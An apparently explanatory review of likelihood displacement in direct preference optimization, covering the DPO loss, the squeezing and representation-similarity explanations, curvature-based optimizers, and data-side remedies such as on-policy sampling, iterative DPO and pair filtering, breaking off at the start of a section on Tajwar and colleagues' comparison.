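# On-policy sampling, iterative DPO and data filtering as remedies for likelihood displacement

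## What is likelihood displacement, and what can be changed in the data?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes language models on comparisons between responses. Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has preferred. Training widens the gap between the probabilities the model assigns to the two. The preferred response often becomes less likely during training, which researchers call likelihood displacement. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so when both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses gain it. Those may be just as good as the preferred one, or they may be wrong or harmful.

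Some remedies change the training loss. Others change only the preference pairs, by drawing fresh responses from the current model, by repeating this in rounds or every few updates, or by removing pairs whose two responses are too similar. A remedy can stop displacement or improve the model without doing both. How much it narrows the gap to online reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own freshly scored answers, is a separate question.

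### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method as a shortcut through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF starts by fitting a reward model, a network that gives any response a numerical score, to human comparisons. It then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the checkpoint where training began. Rafailov and colleagues used the fact that the best possible model under this objective has a known formula. They turned the formula around, so that it expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities. Let Δ(y) be the log probability that the model gives a response y, minus the log probability that the reference model gives it. The reward is then

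$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Delta(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from the reward of another. If the chance that a judge picks one response over the other depends only on that difference (the Bradley–Terry model of preferences), the reward model drops out and a loss on the language model itself remains:

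$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response (also called "chosen" or "winning") and y_l the rejected one. The model being trained, with parameters θ, assigns probability π_θ(y|x) to a whole response y, the frozen reference model assigns π_ref(y|x), and Δ(y) = log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model near the reference, and is often 0.1. The full loss averages this expression over all pairs. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word pieces the model produces one at a time. Long responses therefore have very small probabilities, and log probabilities of −20 or −300 are common.

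The reference model's two log probabilities stay constant during training, so the loss changes only with the difference log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x). If both of the trained model's log probabilities drop by 5, the loss does not change. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) notes that an optimizer can minimize the loss by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, whatever happens to the preferred response's probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that, as a result, two models can improve equally on the same objective while redistributing probability very differently.

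Suppose β is 0.1 and the model starts out identical to the reference, with log probabilities of −20 for the preferred response and −22 for the rejected one. The bracket in the formula is zero, so the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2, or about 0.693. After some training, the log probabilities are −30 and −45. They have fallen by 10 and 23, so the bracket equals 13 and the loss is −log σ(0.1 × 13) = −log σ(1.3), or about 0.24. The loss has fallen by almost two thirds, even though the preferred response has become e^10, or about 22,000, times less likely. The loss would be the same if training had raised the preferred response's log probability to −19 and lowered the rejected one's to −34.

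The gradient of the loss pushes the preferred response's probability up with the same weight as it pushes the rejected one's down. But both pushes update the same network, and lowering the probability of one response can also lower that of a similar one. The shared weight is βσ(−m), where m is β times the bracket, and it shrinks as the pair separates. In the example, σ(−m) falls from 0.5 to about 0.21, so training continues at a bit under half its initial strength even though the preferred response's probability has already collapsed.

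Real training runs look much like the invented one. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 355 million parameters, on 100 pairs from a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Between the first and the thousandth pass over the data, the average log probability of the preferred responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected ones fell from −258.9 to −436.9. The gap between them grew from 11.7 to 128.6. A thousand passes is far more than usual, so the size of the fall means little outside that setting.

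The direction of the change in likelihood does carry over to shorter training. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes over TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with paired summaries. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% kept becoming less likely in each of the next three.

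### Benign and catastrophic displacement

The name comes from Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, who also gave the effect a formal definition. Take a dataset D of preference pairs, a model with parameters θ_init before training and θ_fin after it, and suppose that training has reduced the loss. Likelihood displacement has occurred if

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D} \ln \pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y_w\mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D} \ln \pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y_w\mid x)$$

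The same inequality without the average defines displacement for a single pair. The loss must also have fallen, which excludes runs where training failed. Because the main definition takes an average, a dataset can show displacement even if many of its preferred responses gain probability, or show none even if a minority of them lose much of it.

Razin and colleagues distinguish two cases by where the lost probability goes, which the inequality does not specify. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

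Their simplest experiments, which each use a single prompt and one-token responses, show both harmless and harmful displacement. When they trained Llama-3-8B to answer "Yes" rather than "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03. The tokens that became more likely included "yes" in lower case and "Yes" with a space in front, so the model's answer still meant the same thing. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to answer "No" rather than "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and the tokens that became more likely included "Yes", the opposite answer. These figures are the largest drops during training, averaged over ten prompts. The drop was larger in the harmless case, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to whether displacement does harm.

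Benign displacement is harder to tell from catastrophic displacement when responses are longer, because there are too many possible answers to inspect. Razin and colleagues found a clear catastrophic case in safety training, where models began complying with unsafe requests they had refused. But they suspect that displacement is often benign in general instruction tuning, because DPO regularly improves benchmark results there.

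Several groups noticed the effect before it had this name. Razin and colleagues credit 2024 papers by Pal, Yuan, Rafailov, Tajwar, Pang, Liu and their respective co-authors. In one of these, *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The preferred responses were solutions that reached the right answer, and their log probability fell during standard DPO training. In the same month, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) already called the decline well observed in *From r to Q*, and argued that it should be expected whenever developers first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, as is common practice.

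Later reports find the effect in models that handle images as well as text. In *ACPO* (2026), the preferred response's log probability relative to the reference model rises briefly under standard DPO and then declines steadily. It is less clear how much displacement matters in practice. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) treats it as a critical issue for all DPO-like methods. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that its exact impact is not well known, but considers it a potential reason why online methods can outperform plain DPO.

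### Changing the loss

The obvious fix is to add a term to the loss that depends only on the preferred response. Pang and colleagues added a supervised term, weighted by a constant α, that rewards a higher log probability for that response. The log probability then rose, and accuracy on GSM8K after one round was 73.1%, compared with 61.8% for plain DPO on the same pairs. Cho and colleagues object that the result is sensitive to α, because a small value has little effect and a large one makes the supervised term dominate. DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues, applies a penalty only when the preferred response falls below its reference probability, but driving the rejected response's probability toward zero also minimizes that loss. SquaredPO, the 2026 loss from Pipano and colleagues, divides β by π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for each response, so the effective β on a preferred response grows as its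 probability falls. On TL;DR, the preferred summaries still lost probability, but less than with DPO. After four passes, GPT-4 as judge favored the SquaredPO model over the starting model 51.0% of the time, compared with 34.7% for the DPO model. After one pass, the SquaredPO and DPO models scored about the same on general benchmarks, so reducing displacement had not by itself produced a better model.

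### Changing the pairs

The data-side remedies keep the DPO formula and change the training data. On-policy sampling replaces responses from other sources with responses from the model being trained, or from a very recent copy of it. Iterative and semi-online DPO repeat that sampling as the model changes. Filtering removes pairs whose two responses are too similar. Razin and colleagues measure this similarity with the CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity) score, which is computed from the model's internal representations of the responses. Filtering requires no new responses, so developers can combine it with any sampling schedule.

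"On-policy" and "online" are easy to confuse. In Rafailov and colleagues' original recipe, the starting model writes both responses in each pair, people label them, and the model then trains on that fixed set. The pairs are on-policy at the first update and become less so with each later update. Developers often skip the sampling and reuse public datasets whose responses came from other models or people, so those pairs are off-policy from the start.

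*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) orders the possible schedules by the synchronization interval s, the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses.

| Schedule | When the model generates new responses | Interval s |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Once, before training starts | Infinite |
| Iterative DPO | Once per round, after training on the whole current set | One full round, often thousands of updates |
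| Semi-online DPO | Every few updates | 5, 10 or 100 in the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues |
| Online DPO | At every update | 1 |

Pang and colleagues' experiment on GSM8K is a typical example of iterative DPO, apart from the extra term in the loss. They started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model and ran four rounds. In each round, the current model generated 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems. The researchers paired solutions that reached right answers with solutions that reached wrong ones, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs, and trained the model on these pairs for up to 5,000 updates. The resulting model was both the generator and the reference model for the next round.

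Human judges cannot label new responses fast enough, so the labels have to be automatic. A program can check the final answer to a math problem, but for open-ended requests a reward model has to score the responses, and Lanchantin and colleagues pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest. Every schedule except offline therefore depends on automatic labels, including any that are wrong. Shorter intervals also slow training, because generation must pause more often for the latest weights, whereas offline training can generate all its responses in parallel in advance.

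The reinforcement learning methods that people usually compare DPO with are at the far end of the scale. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the model writes a response and a reward model or answer checker scores it. A learned value function estimates the expected score, and the actual score minus this estimate is the advantage. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. It also clips the update, so that a token stops contributing once its probability has moved in the intended direction by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, since the model generated the response.

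Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now common for training reasoning models, needs no value function. The model generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. The standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. Without the division, the correct solutions get an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Online DPO could train on the same eight solutions, but it would use only which response in a pair scored higher, so a pair with nearly equal rewards would count as much as a pair with very different ones.

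## Why does the preferred response lose probability?

DPO's upward and downward pushes interfere with each other. For a single pair and very small steps, Razin and colleagues express the speed at which the preferred response's log probability changes as

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) = c\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big)$$

Here g_w is the gradient of the preferred response's log probability, meaning the change in the model's parameters that raises it fastest, and g_l is the same for the rejected response. The positive number c is the pair's weight. The first term measures how much training on the preferred response raises its own log probability. The second measures how much training against the rejected response lowers the preferred response's log probability. The preferred response loses probability whenever the second term is larger than the first.

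There are two main explanations for why the preferred response loses so much probability. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute the loss to the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, while Razin and colleagues attribute it to overlap between the model's internal representations of the preferred and dispreferred responses. These explanations lead to different advice about which pairs to train on.

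### The squeezing effect

At each position in a response, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Ren and Sutherland start with a simplified model in which answers are one token long and only the final layer is trained. In this model, if training only pushes the rejected answer down, that answer's logit falls in proportion to 1 − p_l, where p_l is its probability. The logit of every other answer i rises in proportion to its probability p_i, so the most likely of these answers rise the most.

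A higher logit does not guarantee a higher probability. An answer gains only if its logit rises by more than the average over all answers, weighted by their probabilities. For any answer except the rejected one, the log probability therefore changes at the rate

$$p_i + p_l - \sum_j p_j^2$$

per unit of step size. The sum at the end is the chance that two independent samples from the model are the same answer. It is close to one when the model strongly favors a single answer.

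Both cases below involve a prompt with four possible answers. The rejected answer is very unlikely in the first case and the most likely of the four in the second.

| Answer | Probability, case 1 | Rate, case 1 | Probability, case 2 | Rate, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.80 | +0.16 | 0.40 | +0.47 |
| Preferred | 0.10 | −0.54 | 0.10 | +0.17 |
| Third | 0.08 | −0.56 | 0.08 | +0.15 |
| Rejected | 0.02 | −1.62 | 0.42 | −0.51 |

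In case 1, pushing down the rejected answer also lowers the preferred and third answers, and only the top answer gains probability. A full step of size 1 would raise the top answer from 0.80 to 0.90 and lower the preferred one from 0.10 to 0.056. The rejected answer started at only 0.02, so most of the top answer's gain comes from the preferred and third answers. In case 2, the rejected answer starts with a high probability, and all three other answers gain.

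Ren and Sutherland call the first pattern the squeezing effect. For the simplified model, they prove only that the rejected answer always loses probability and that the most likely of the remaining answers always gains it. Squeezing also tends to get worse when the model's distribution is more concentrated, when the rejected answer is less likely to begin with, and when the learning rate is higher. Ren (2025) offers an intuition in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. When an answer's logit is already very low, an efficient way to lower its probability further is to increase the total that the softmax divides by, and raising the top logit increases that total most.

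In a simulation with 50 classes, Ren and Sutherland showed that the result of pushing down a class depends on how likely it already was. They gave classes 5 to 11 high probabilities, with class 11 the highest, and took one step to push down a single class. When they pushed down class 11, its probability went to classes 6, 9 and 10, and the unlikely classes hardly changed. When they instead pushed down class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, class 11 gained a lot and every other class fell, including the fairly likely 6, 9 and 10. The effect was more pronounced with 1,000 classes, and a language model's vocabulary is much larger still.

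Ren and Sutherland then looked for squeezing in real language models. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with roughly 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 existing preference pairs from either Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues or UltraFeedback, both public datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log probabilities of the two training responses and of several texts the models never trained on, such as ChatGPT's rewordings of each response.

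Preferred responses, rejected responses and rewordings of both all became less likely as training went on. Preferred responses lost probability more slowly than their rewordings, and rejected responses lost it faster than theirs. Rewordings of preferred responses also lost less than rewordings of rejected ones. These differences fit a simple explanation in which training raises the probability of preferred responses, lowers that of rejected ones, and affects similar text in the same way. But that explanation does not account for the drop in all four groups.

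The lost probability moved to the model's most likely tokens. At each position in the preferred response, Ren and Sutherland took the model's most likely next token, given the preferred text so far, and added up the log probabilities of these greedy choices. Over eight passes through the data, the total rose from −113 to −63. For comparison, supervised fine-tuning raised the log probability of the preferred responses, which it targets directly, from −130 to −90. The greedy tokens may not form a good or even coherent answer, because each continues the preferred text, not the greedy token before it. Ren and Sutherland suspect that this concentration of probability is why models sometimes get stuck repeating phrases after DPO.

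They also varied the length of supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses before DPO. Log probabilities fell faster during DPO after ten passes of fine-tuning than after one. The squeezing account predicts this, since longer fine-tuning concentrates the distribution and leaves rejected responses with lower probability. This result is weaker evidence than the greedy-token result because *From r to Q* had already predicted a decline after such fine-tuning for a different reason.

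If squeezing is the problem, the remedy is to push down only responses that the model is fairly likely to write. Responses sampled from the model being trained mostly lack the very low-probability tokens that often appear in responses from people or other models. Even a sampled response has a tiny probability as a whole, but only the probability of each token matters here, because squeezing happens one token at a time.

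Ren and Sutherland expect on-policy sampling to help for this reason, and suspect it helps in other ways. They did not track on-policy DPO because its responses change with every generation, which makes a fixed set of probe responses hard to use. They tested the idea by using supervised training on both answers before DPO. This made the rejected responses more likely and slowed the decline. They also warn that repeated rounds could amplify existing biases if each round makes the model favor its most likely outputs more strongly and the next round samples from that model.

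### Similar representations

Razin and colleagues let more of the network change by treating two kinds of vector as freely trainable, a common simplification in deep learning theory. The first is the unembedding W_z, which the model's final layer stores for each token z. The second is the hidden embedding h, which the rest of the network computes from the prompt and the text so far. A token's logit is the inner product ⟨W_z, h⟩, which is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions.

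To widen the gap between the preferred and the rejected token, training moves h along the difference W_{y_w} − W_{y_l}. This changes every other token's logit too, by an amount that depends on how well the token's unembedding lines up with the difference. Theorem 1 covers training on a single pair of one-token responses. At any moment in training, the change in the preferred token's log probability is more negative the larger the following quantity is:

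$$\langle W_{y_w}, W_{y_l}\rangle + \sum_{z\neq y_w,y_l}\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$$

The first term is large when the preferred and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings. The second term is large when the unembeddings of other tokens align with the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, and tokens that are already likely contribute more to it.

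Suppose there are only three tokens, with two-dimensional unembeddings: No at (1, 0), Never at (1.5, −0.5) and Yes at (−1, 0). Their probabilities are 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the training pair prefers No to Never. Subtracting Never from No gives (−0.5, 0.5), which points away from No because Never lies further out in No's direction. If the unembeddings stay fixed and h moves by this vector, the logits change by −0.5 for No, −1 for Never and +0.5 for Yes. The probability-weighted average of these changes is −0.425. Subtracting it from each logit change gives the rate at which each token's log probability changes, which is −0.075 for No, −0.575 for Never and +0.925 for Yes.

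The loss has fallen because the gap between No and Never has widened, but No has become less likely. Four such moves in a row would lower the probability of No from 0.85 to 0.13 and raise that of Yes from 0.10 to 0.86.

The example works only because the unembeddings stay fixed. Training them too adds a term, (1 − p_w + p_l)‖h‖², to the rate for the preferred token. This term is never negative, and with the vectors above it would be large enough to make No rise. Theorem 1 therefore gives the direction of similarity's effect but does not guarantee that the preferred token falls. Only experiments can show how often it does in real models.

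By Theorem 2, the log probabilities of the other tokens grow in proportion to how well their unembeddings align with W_{y_w} − W_{y_l}, apart from a shift that is the same for all of them. Unembeddings are known to encode meaning roughly linearly, so subtracting the unembedding of "Never" from that of "No" can remove much of the negative meaning. The remainder may point toward something unrelated or even opposite. Razin and colleagues often found that the part of the difference perpendicular to the preferred token's unembedding was relatively large.

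Razin and colleagues tested this in real models with a single-token experiment, two results of which appeared earlier as examples of benign and catastrophic displacement. The prompts come from Persona, a dataset of statements that the model has to agree or disagree with. They gave each model one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, then trained it with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table lists the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

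| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Gaining tokens with a similar meaning | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" | none listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variant of "no" | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" | none listed |
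| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" | none listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the preferred and dispreferred tokens were opposites, other spellings of the preferred token gained the most probability. Tokens opposite in meaning to the preferred one also gained when the pair was close in meaning. Yet in Llama-3-8B, the preferred token's probability fell more when the model was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No" than "Sure" over "Yes", although "sure" and "yes" are much closer in meaning. The theorem concerns the geometry of the model's vectors, and words with opposite meanings can have similar vectors.

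Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, many training examples or tokens, or the initial supervised fine-tuning. The experiment shows that displacement can occur without any of them. It used one prompt with one-token answers, for which an 8-billion-parameter model has ample capacity. Razin and colleagues saw similar drops when they skipped the supervised fine-tuning, and also when they replaced DPO with IPO, a related preference loss.

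Theorem 3 extends the analysis to responses of many tokens, where the hidden embeddings matter as well as the unembeddings. It involves inner products between the hidden embeddings at each position in the preferred response and those at each position in the rejected response, as well as inner products among the positions of the preferred response. Each inner product is multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's predictions at the two positions. Razin and colleagues found these coefficients to be mostly positive across several models and datasets. When they are positive, larger inner products between the two responses push the preferred response's probability down, while larger inner products within the preferred response push it up. Setting every coefficient to one reduces the balance of these two effects to the CHES score.

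Other pairs in the dataset can make the preferred response's probability fall further. This happens if one prompt's preferred response is another prompt's rejected response. Razin and colleagues also prove, for one-token responses, that a pair with completely different responses can contribute. It typically does so if the model, given the first prompt, already assigns a higher probability to the other pair's preferred response than to that pair's rejected one. Training on the other pair then shifts probability toward its preferred response on both prompts.

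On this account, the remedy is to train on pairs whose two responses the model represents differently. The probability of the rejected response matters less.

### Does the upward push cancel squeezing?

Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot fully explain displacement, because DPO never pushes the rejected answer down without also pushing the preferred answer up. In case 1 of the four-answer example, the downward push lowers the preferred answer's log probability at a rate of 0.54, but the upward push raises it at a rate of 1.46, for a net rate of +0.92. The top answer, which under squeezing should absorb the lost probability, declines at a rate of 0.08 when both pushes apply.

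If the logits can move freely, a paired update changes the preferred answer's log probability at the rate 1 − p_w + p_l, which is never negative, whatever the probabilities p_w and p_l of the preferred and dispreferred answers. Razin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the simplified model that Ren and Sutherland analyze. If the hidden embedding stays fixed and responses are one token long, training on a pair never makes its preferred token less likely. With one-token responses, displacement therefore requires the hidden embedding to change, which the squeezing analysis leaves out.

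Ren and Sutherland had acknowledged that the upward push cancels the downward one when both responses have the same context, but argued that squeezing still dominates when the contexts differ. Ren develops this argument in his doctoral thesis. Two responses share a context only until they diverge. After that, the two pushes act on continuations of different texts, so they cancel less with each token. Over many different tokens, upward pushes also spread probability out, while downward pushes all move it to the same few tokens that were already most likely.

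To check this, Ren built a tiny model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens that predicts each token from the one before it. He drew random sequences of equal length as positive and negative examples, kept the features frozen and trained only the output layer. The model's predictions became flatter when he trained on positive examples alone, but more peaked when he trained on equally strong positive and negative examples. This is evidence against the claim that pairing removes squeezing altogether. However, Ren measured the shape of the distributions and not the probability of the positive sequences, so the experiment does not establish that squeezing makes preferred responses lose probability.

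Each explanation has trouble accounting for a result that the other side reports. In the single-token experiment, supervised fine-tuning had raised the preferred token's probability to between 0.65 and 0.99 on average, so it was usually the model's most likely token at the start. Squeezing would have moved probability toward that token, but the token lost probability in every run. The growth rate in Theorem 2 does not depend on how likely a token already is, so the theorem does not explain the steep rise in the probability of greedy tokens that Ren and Sutherland measured.

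The two accounts are compatible because they concern different parts of the network. Training the final layer produces squeezing, and training the layers below it produces the effects of similar unembeddings. Both happen at once in an ordinary DPO run, and neither group measured how much each contributes to the drop in probability of long preferred responses.

### Curvature

A third account, from 2026, describes squeezing in terms of the shape of the loss. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the simplified model with fixed features. They follow the residual, which is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a target vector with a 1 for the answer in question and a 0 for all others. They split the residual into components along the directions in which the loss curves independently. To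 a close approximation, one training step multiplies each component by

$$1 - \eta\,\mu\,\lambda$$

where η is the learning rate, μ is the squared length of the feature vector and λ is the curvature in that direction. For the preferred answer η is positive, so the components shrink. Pushing an answer down amounts to training on it with a negative learning rate, so the components grow, and they grow fastest where the curvature is highest. In case 1 of the four-answer example, the direction of highest curvature sets the top answer against the preferred and third answers. Growth along it raises the first and lowers the other two, which is the squeezing effect again.

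Luo and colleagues use "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" interchangeably. Their analysis treats the upward and downward pushes separately and holds the features fixed, so Razin and colleagues' objection applies to it too. The analysis is better seen as a more detailed description of squeezing than as an account of an independent cause of displacement.

The remedy it suggests changes the optimizer, not the preference pairs. Sharpness-aware minimization computes each gradient at slightly shifted weights, where the loss is higher, which discourages movement in directions of high curvature. Luo and colleagues shift only the output layer's weights, which adds 2–3% to training time. When they trained GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B this way, the preferred responses became more likely and the most confident responses stopped gaining probability. Models also improved by varying amounts. Mistral-7B's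 length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, rose from 13.1% with plain DPO to 13.9%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, rose from 19.0% to 23.1%.

Luo and colleagues also repeated the safety training from Razin and colleagues with Gemma-2B-IT, a small chat model. On unsafe test prompts, the model refused 72.3% of the time before training, 70.8% after DPO and 75.4% after DPO with the modified optimizer. Filtering out similar pairs gave 78.5%, and both remedies together gave 87.7%. Their effects would plausibly add up if they act on different causes. But the rates correspond to only about 65 test prompts, so the modified optimizer produced three more refusals than plain DPO.

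### Likely or distinct

The two main explanations, squeezing and similarity, imply different choices of training pairs. Squeezing does the least damage when the model is likely to generate the rejected response, which favors sampling responses from the model itself. Similarity does the least damage when the model's representations of the two responses are far apart, but responses sampled from the same model for the same prompt are often alike.

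In their safety experiment, Razin and colleagues sampled both responses in each pair from the model they were about to train, as the squeezing account recommends. The models already refused most unsafe requests, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO then taught the models to prefer one refusal over another, and the on-policy pairs did not prevent the catastrophic displacement described earlier.

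Choosing very different responses also has a drawback. A response that differs sharply from what the model usually writes often has low probability under the model, and pushing down unlikely tokens causes squeezing. If Ren is right, the upward push also cancels less of the squeezing when the two responses have less in common. The ideal rejected response is one that the model is likely to write but that differs clearly from the preferred one. Such pairs are scarce for prompts that the model nearly always answers the same way.

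## How are pairs regenerated from the current model, and does that keep preferred responses likely?

The squeezing account suggests that pairs regenerated from the current model will keep preferred responses likely, but the similarity account is a reason to doubt this.

### The procedure and its first versions

A tutorial, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), describes fully online DPO as a loop:

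1. The current model generates several responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.
4. The model trains on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.
5. The updated model generates new responses, and the loop starts again.

Iterative and semi-online DPO use the same steps but train for longer before the fifth.

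Guo and colleagues ran such a loop at every update in online AI feedback (OAIF), published in February 2024. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that the current model writes two responses and another language model picks the better one, because human labels would cost too much. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) notes that OAIF takes its labels from a stronger model, which developers do not always have. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding language models, introduced in January 2024, don't need a stronger model. The model grades its own responses, trains on the resulting pairs with DPO, and repeats this in rounds.

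According to Pang and colleagues, self-rewarding models improved a lot at following instructions but only modestly at reasoning, where language models have trouble verifying answers. Their method, iterative reasoning preference optimization, compares final answers with known solutions instead. To check whether a second round helps only by adding more pairs, they doubled the number of pairs in the first round. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73.1% to 74.8%, while a second round with fresh pairs raised it to 78.0%. The third and fourth rounds reached 81.1% and 81.6%, so the gains had nearly stopped. All of these runs used the extra supervised term in the loss.

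### Samples, temperature and pairing

OAIF draws two responses per prompt, so there is only one possible pair. Drawing more samples makes it possible to choose a pair with a larger difference in quality, but it takes more compute. Pang and colleagues generate 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems, or about 225,000 solutions per round.

The sampling temperature controls how varied the responses are. The model divides its logits by the temperature before applying the softmax, so if a token has a 10% probability at temperature 1 and there is only one alternative, its probability is 4% at 0.7 and 16% at 1.3. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) uses 0.7 and samples at each step only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. Sampling this way keeps rejected responses in the region where squeezing is mild, but it also makes the two responses more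 alike. Pang and colleagues started at 0.8 on GSM8K and went up to 1.3 in later rounds because they needed enough wrong answers.

A prompt that the model always answers correctly yields no pair. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Pang and colleagues had about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. A prompt also yields no pair when the model never answers it correctly. For GSM8K, they added the dataset's human-written solution to the set of correct answers so that it was never empty, so their pairs were not purely on-policy.

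Pairing the best response with the worst gives the largest score gap but leaves the responses in between unused. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) use more of them in *Property-Driven Protein Inverse Folding with Multi-Objective Preference Alignment*, which applies semi-online DPO to ProteinMPNN, a model that proposes amino acid sequences for a given protein shape. For each shape, the model generates eight sequences at temperature 1.0, ten times the temperature used for evaluation. The researchers rank the sequences and pair the first with the fifth, the second with the sixth, and so on, dropping any pair whose scores are too close.

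### Scoring and its errors

Checking a final answer against a known solution takes almost no compute, but a reward model has to process every response and may be as large as the model being trained. Hou and colleagues score sequences partly with programs that predict protein structure, so they generate and score them in large batches between training phases. They cite Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that semi-online training works about as well as fully online training.

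He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Direct Advantage Regression* that a language model's numerical scores agree with human judgments more often than its choices between two responses do.

Any mistake by the scorer becomes a training label. A random guess on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time, so some of Pang and colleagues' preferred responses for ARC reached the right answer by luck after bad reasoning, though accuracy still improved. With reward models, choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses makes the problem worse. Suppose that all responses to a prompt are equally good and that the scorer's errors follow a normal distribution. On average, the top score then exceeds the true quality by 0.56 standard deviations with 2 samples, by 1.42 with 8 and by 2.04 with 30. The lowest score falls below the true quality by the same amounts, so a large gap between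 the scores can be entirely due to error.

Errors of this kind are hard to notice if the same scorer also evaluates the result. In one of Hou and colleagues' variants, predicted solubility on existing protein structures rose from 0.719 to 0.884. The program that predicted solubility had also supplied the training scores, and the researchers have not yet tested the proteins in a laboratory.

### Whether to refresh the reference model

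The generator must be updated for pairs to keep coming from the current model, but the reference model can stay fixed. Pang and colleagues use the previous round's model as the new reference, while *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) rebuilds its pairs every round and keeps the initial model as the reference throughout.

If the reference is refreshed each round, the trained model starts every round identical to it. Every pair then has its full initial weight, and the model can move as far again as it did in the previous round. A frozen reference instead limits the total distance. Refreshing can also hide displacement from developers who record log probabilities relative to the reference. These relative values restart at zero each round, so three successive drops of 10 are never recorded as a drop of 30.

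### Tajwar and colleagues' comparison

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tried to separate on-policy sampling from the negative gradient, the part of an update that lowers the probability of a bad response. Training methods often combine the two, as PPO does. Offline DPO uses only the negative gradient, and fine-tuning on the best of several fresh samples uses only on-policy sampling.

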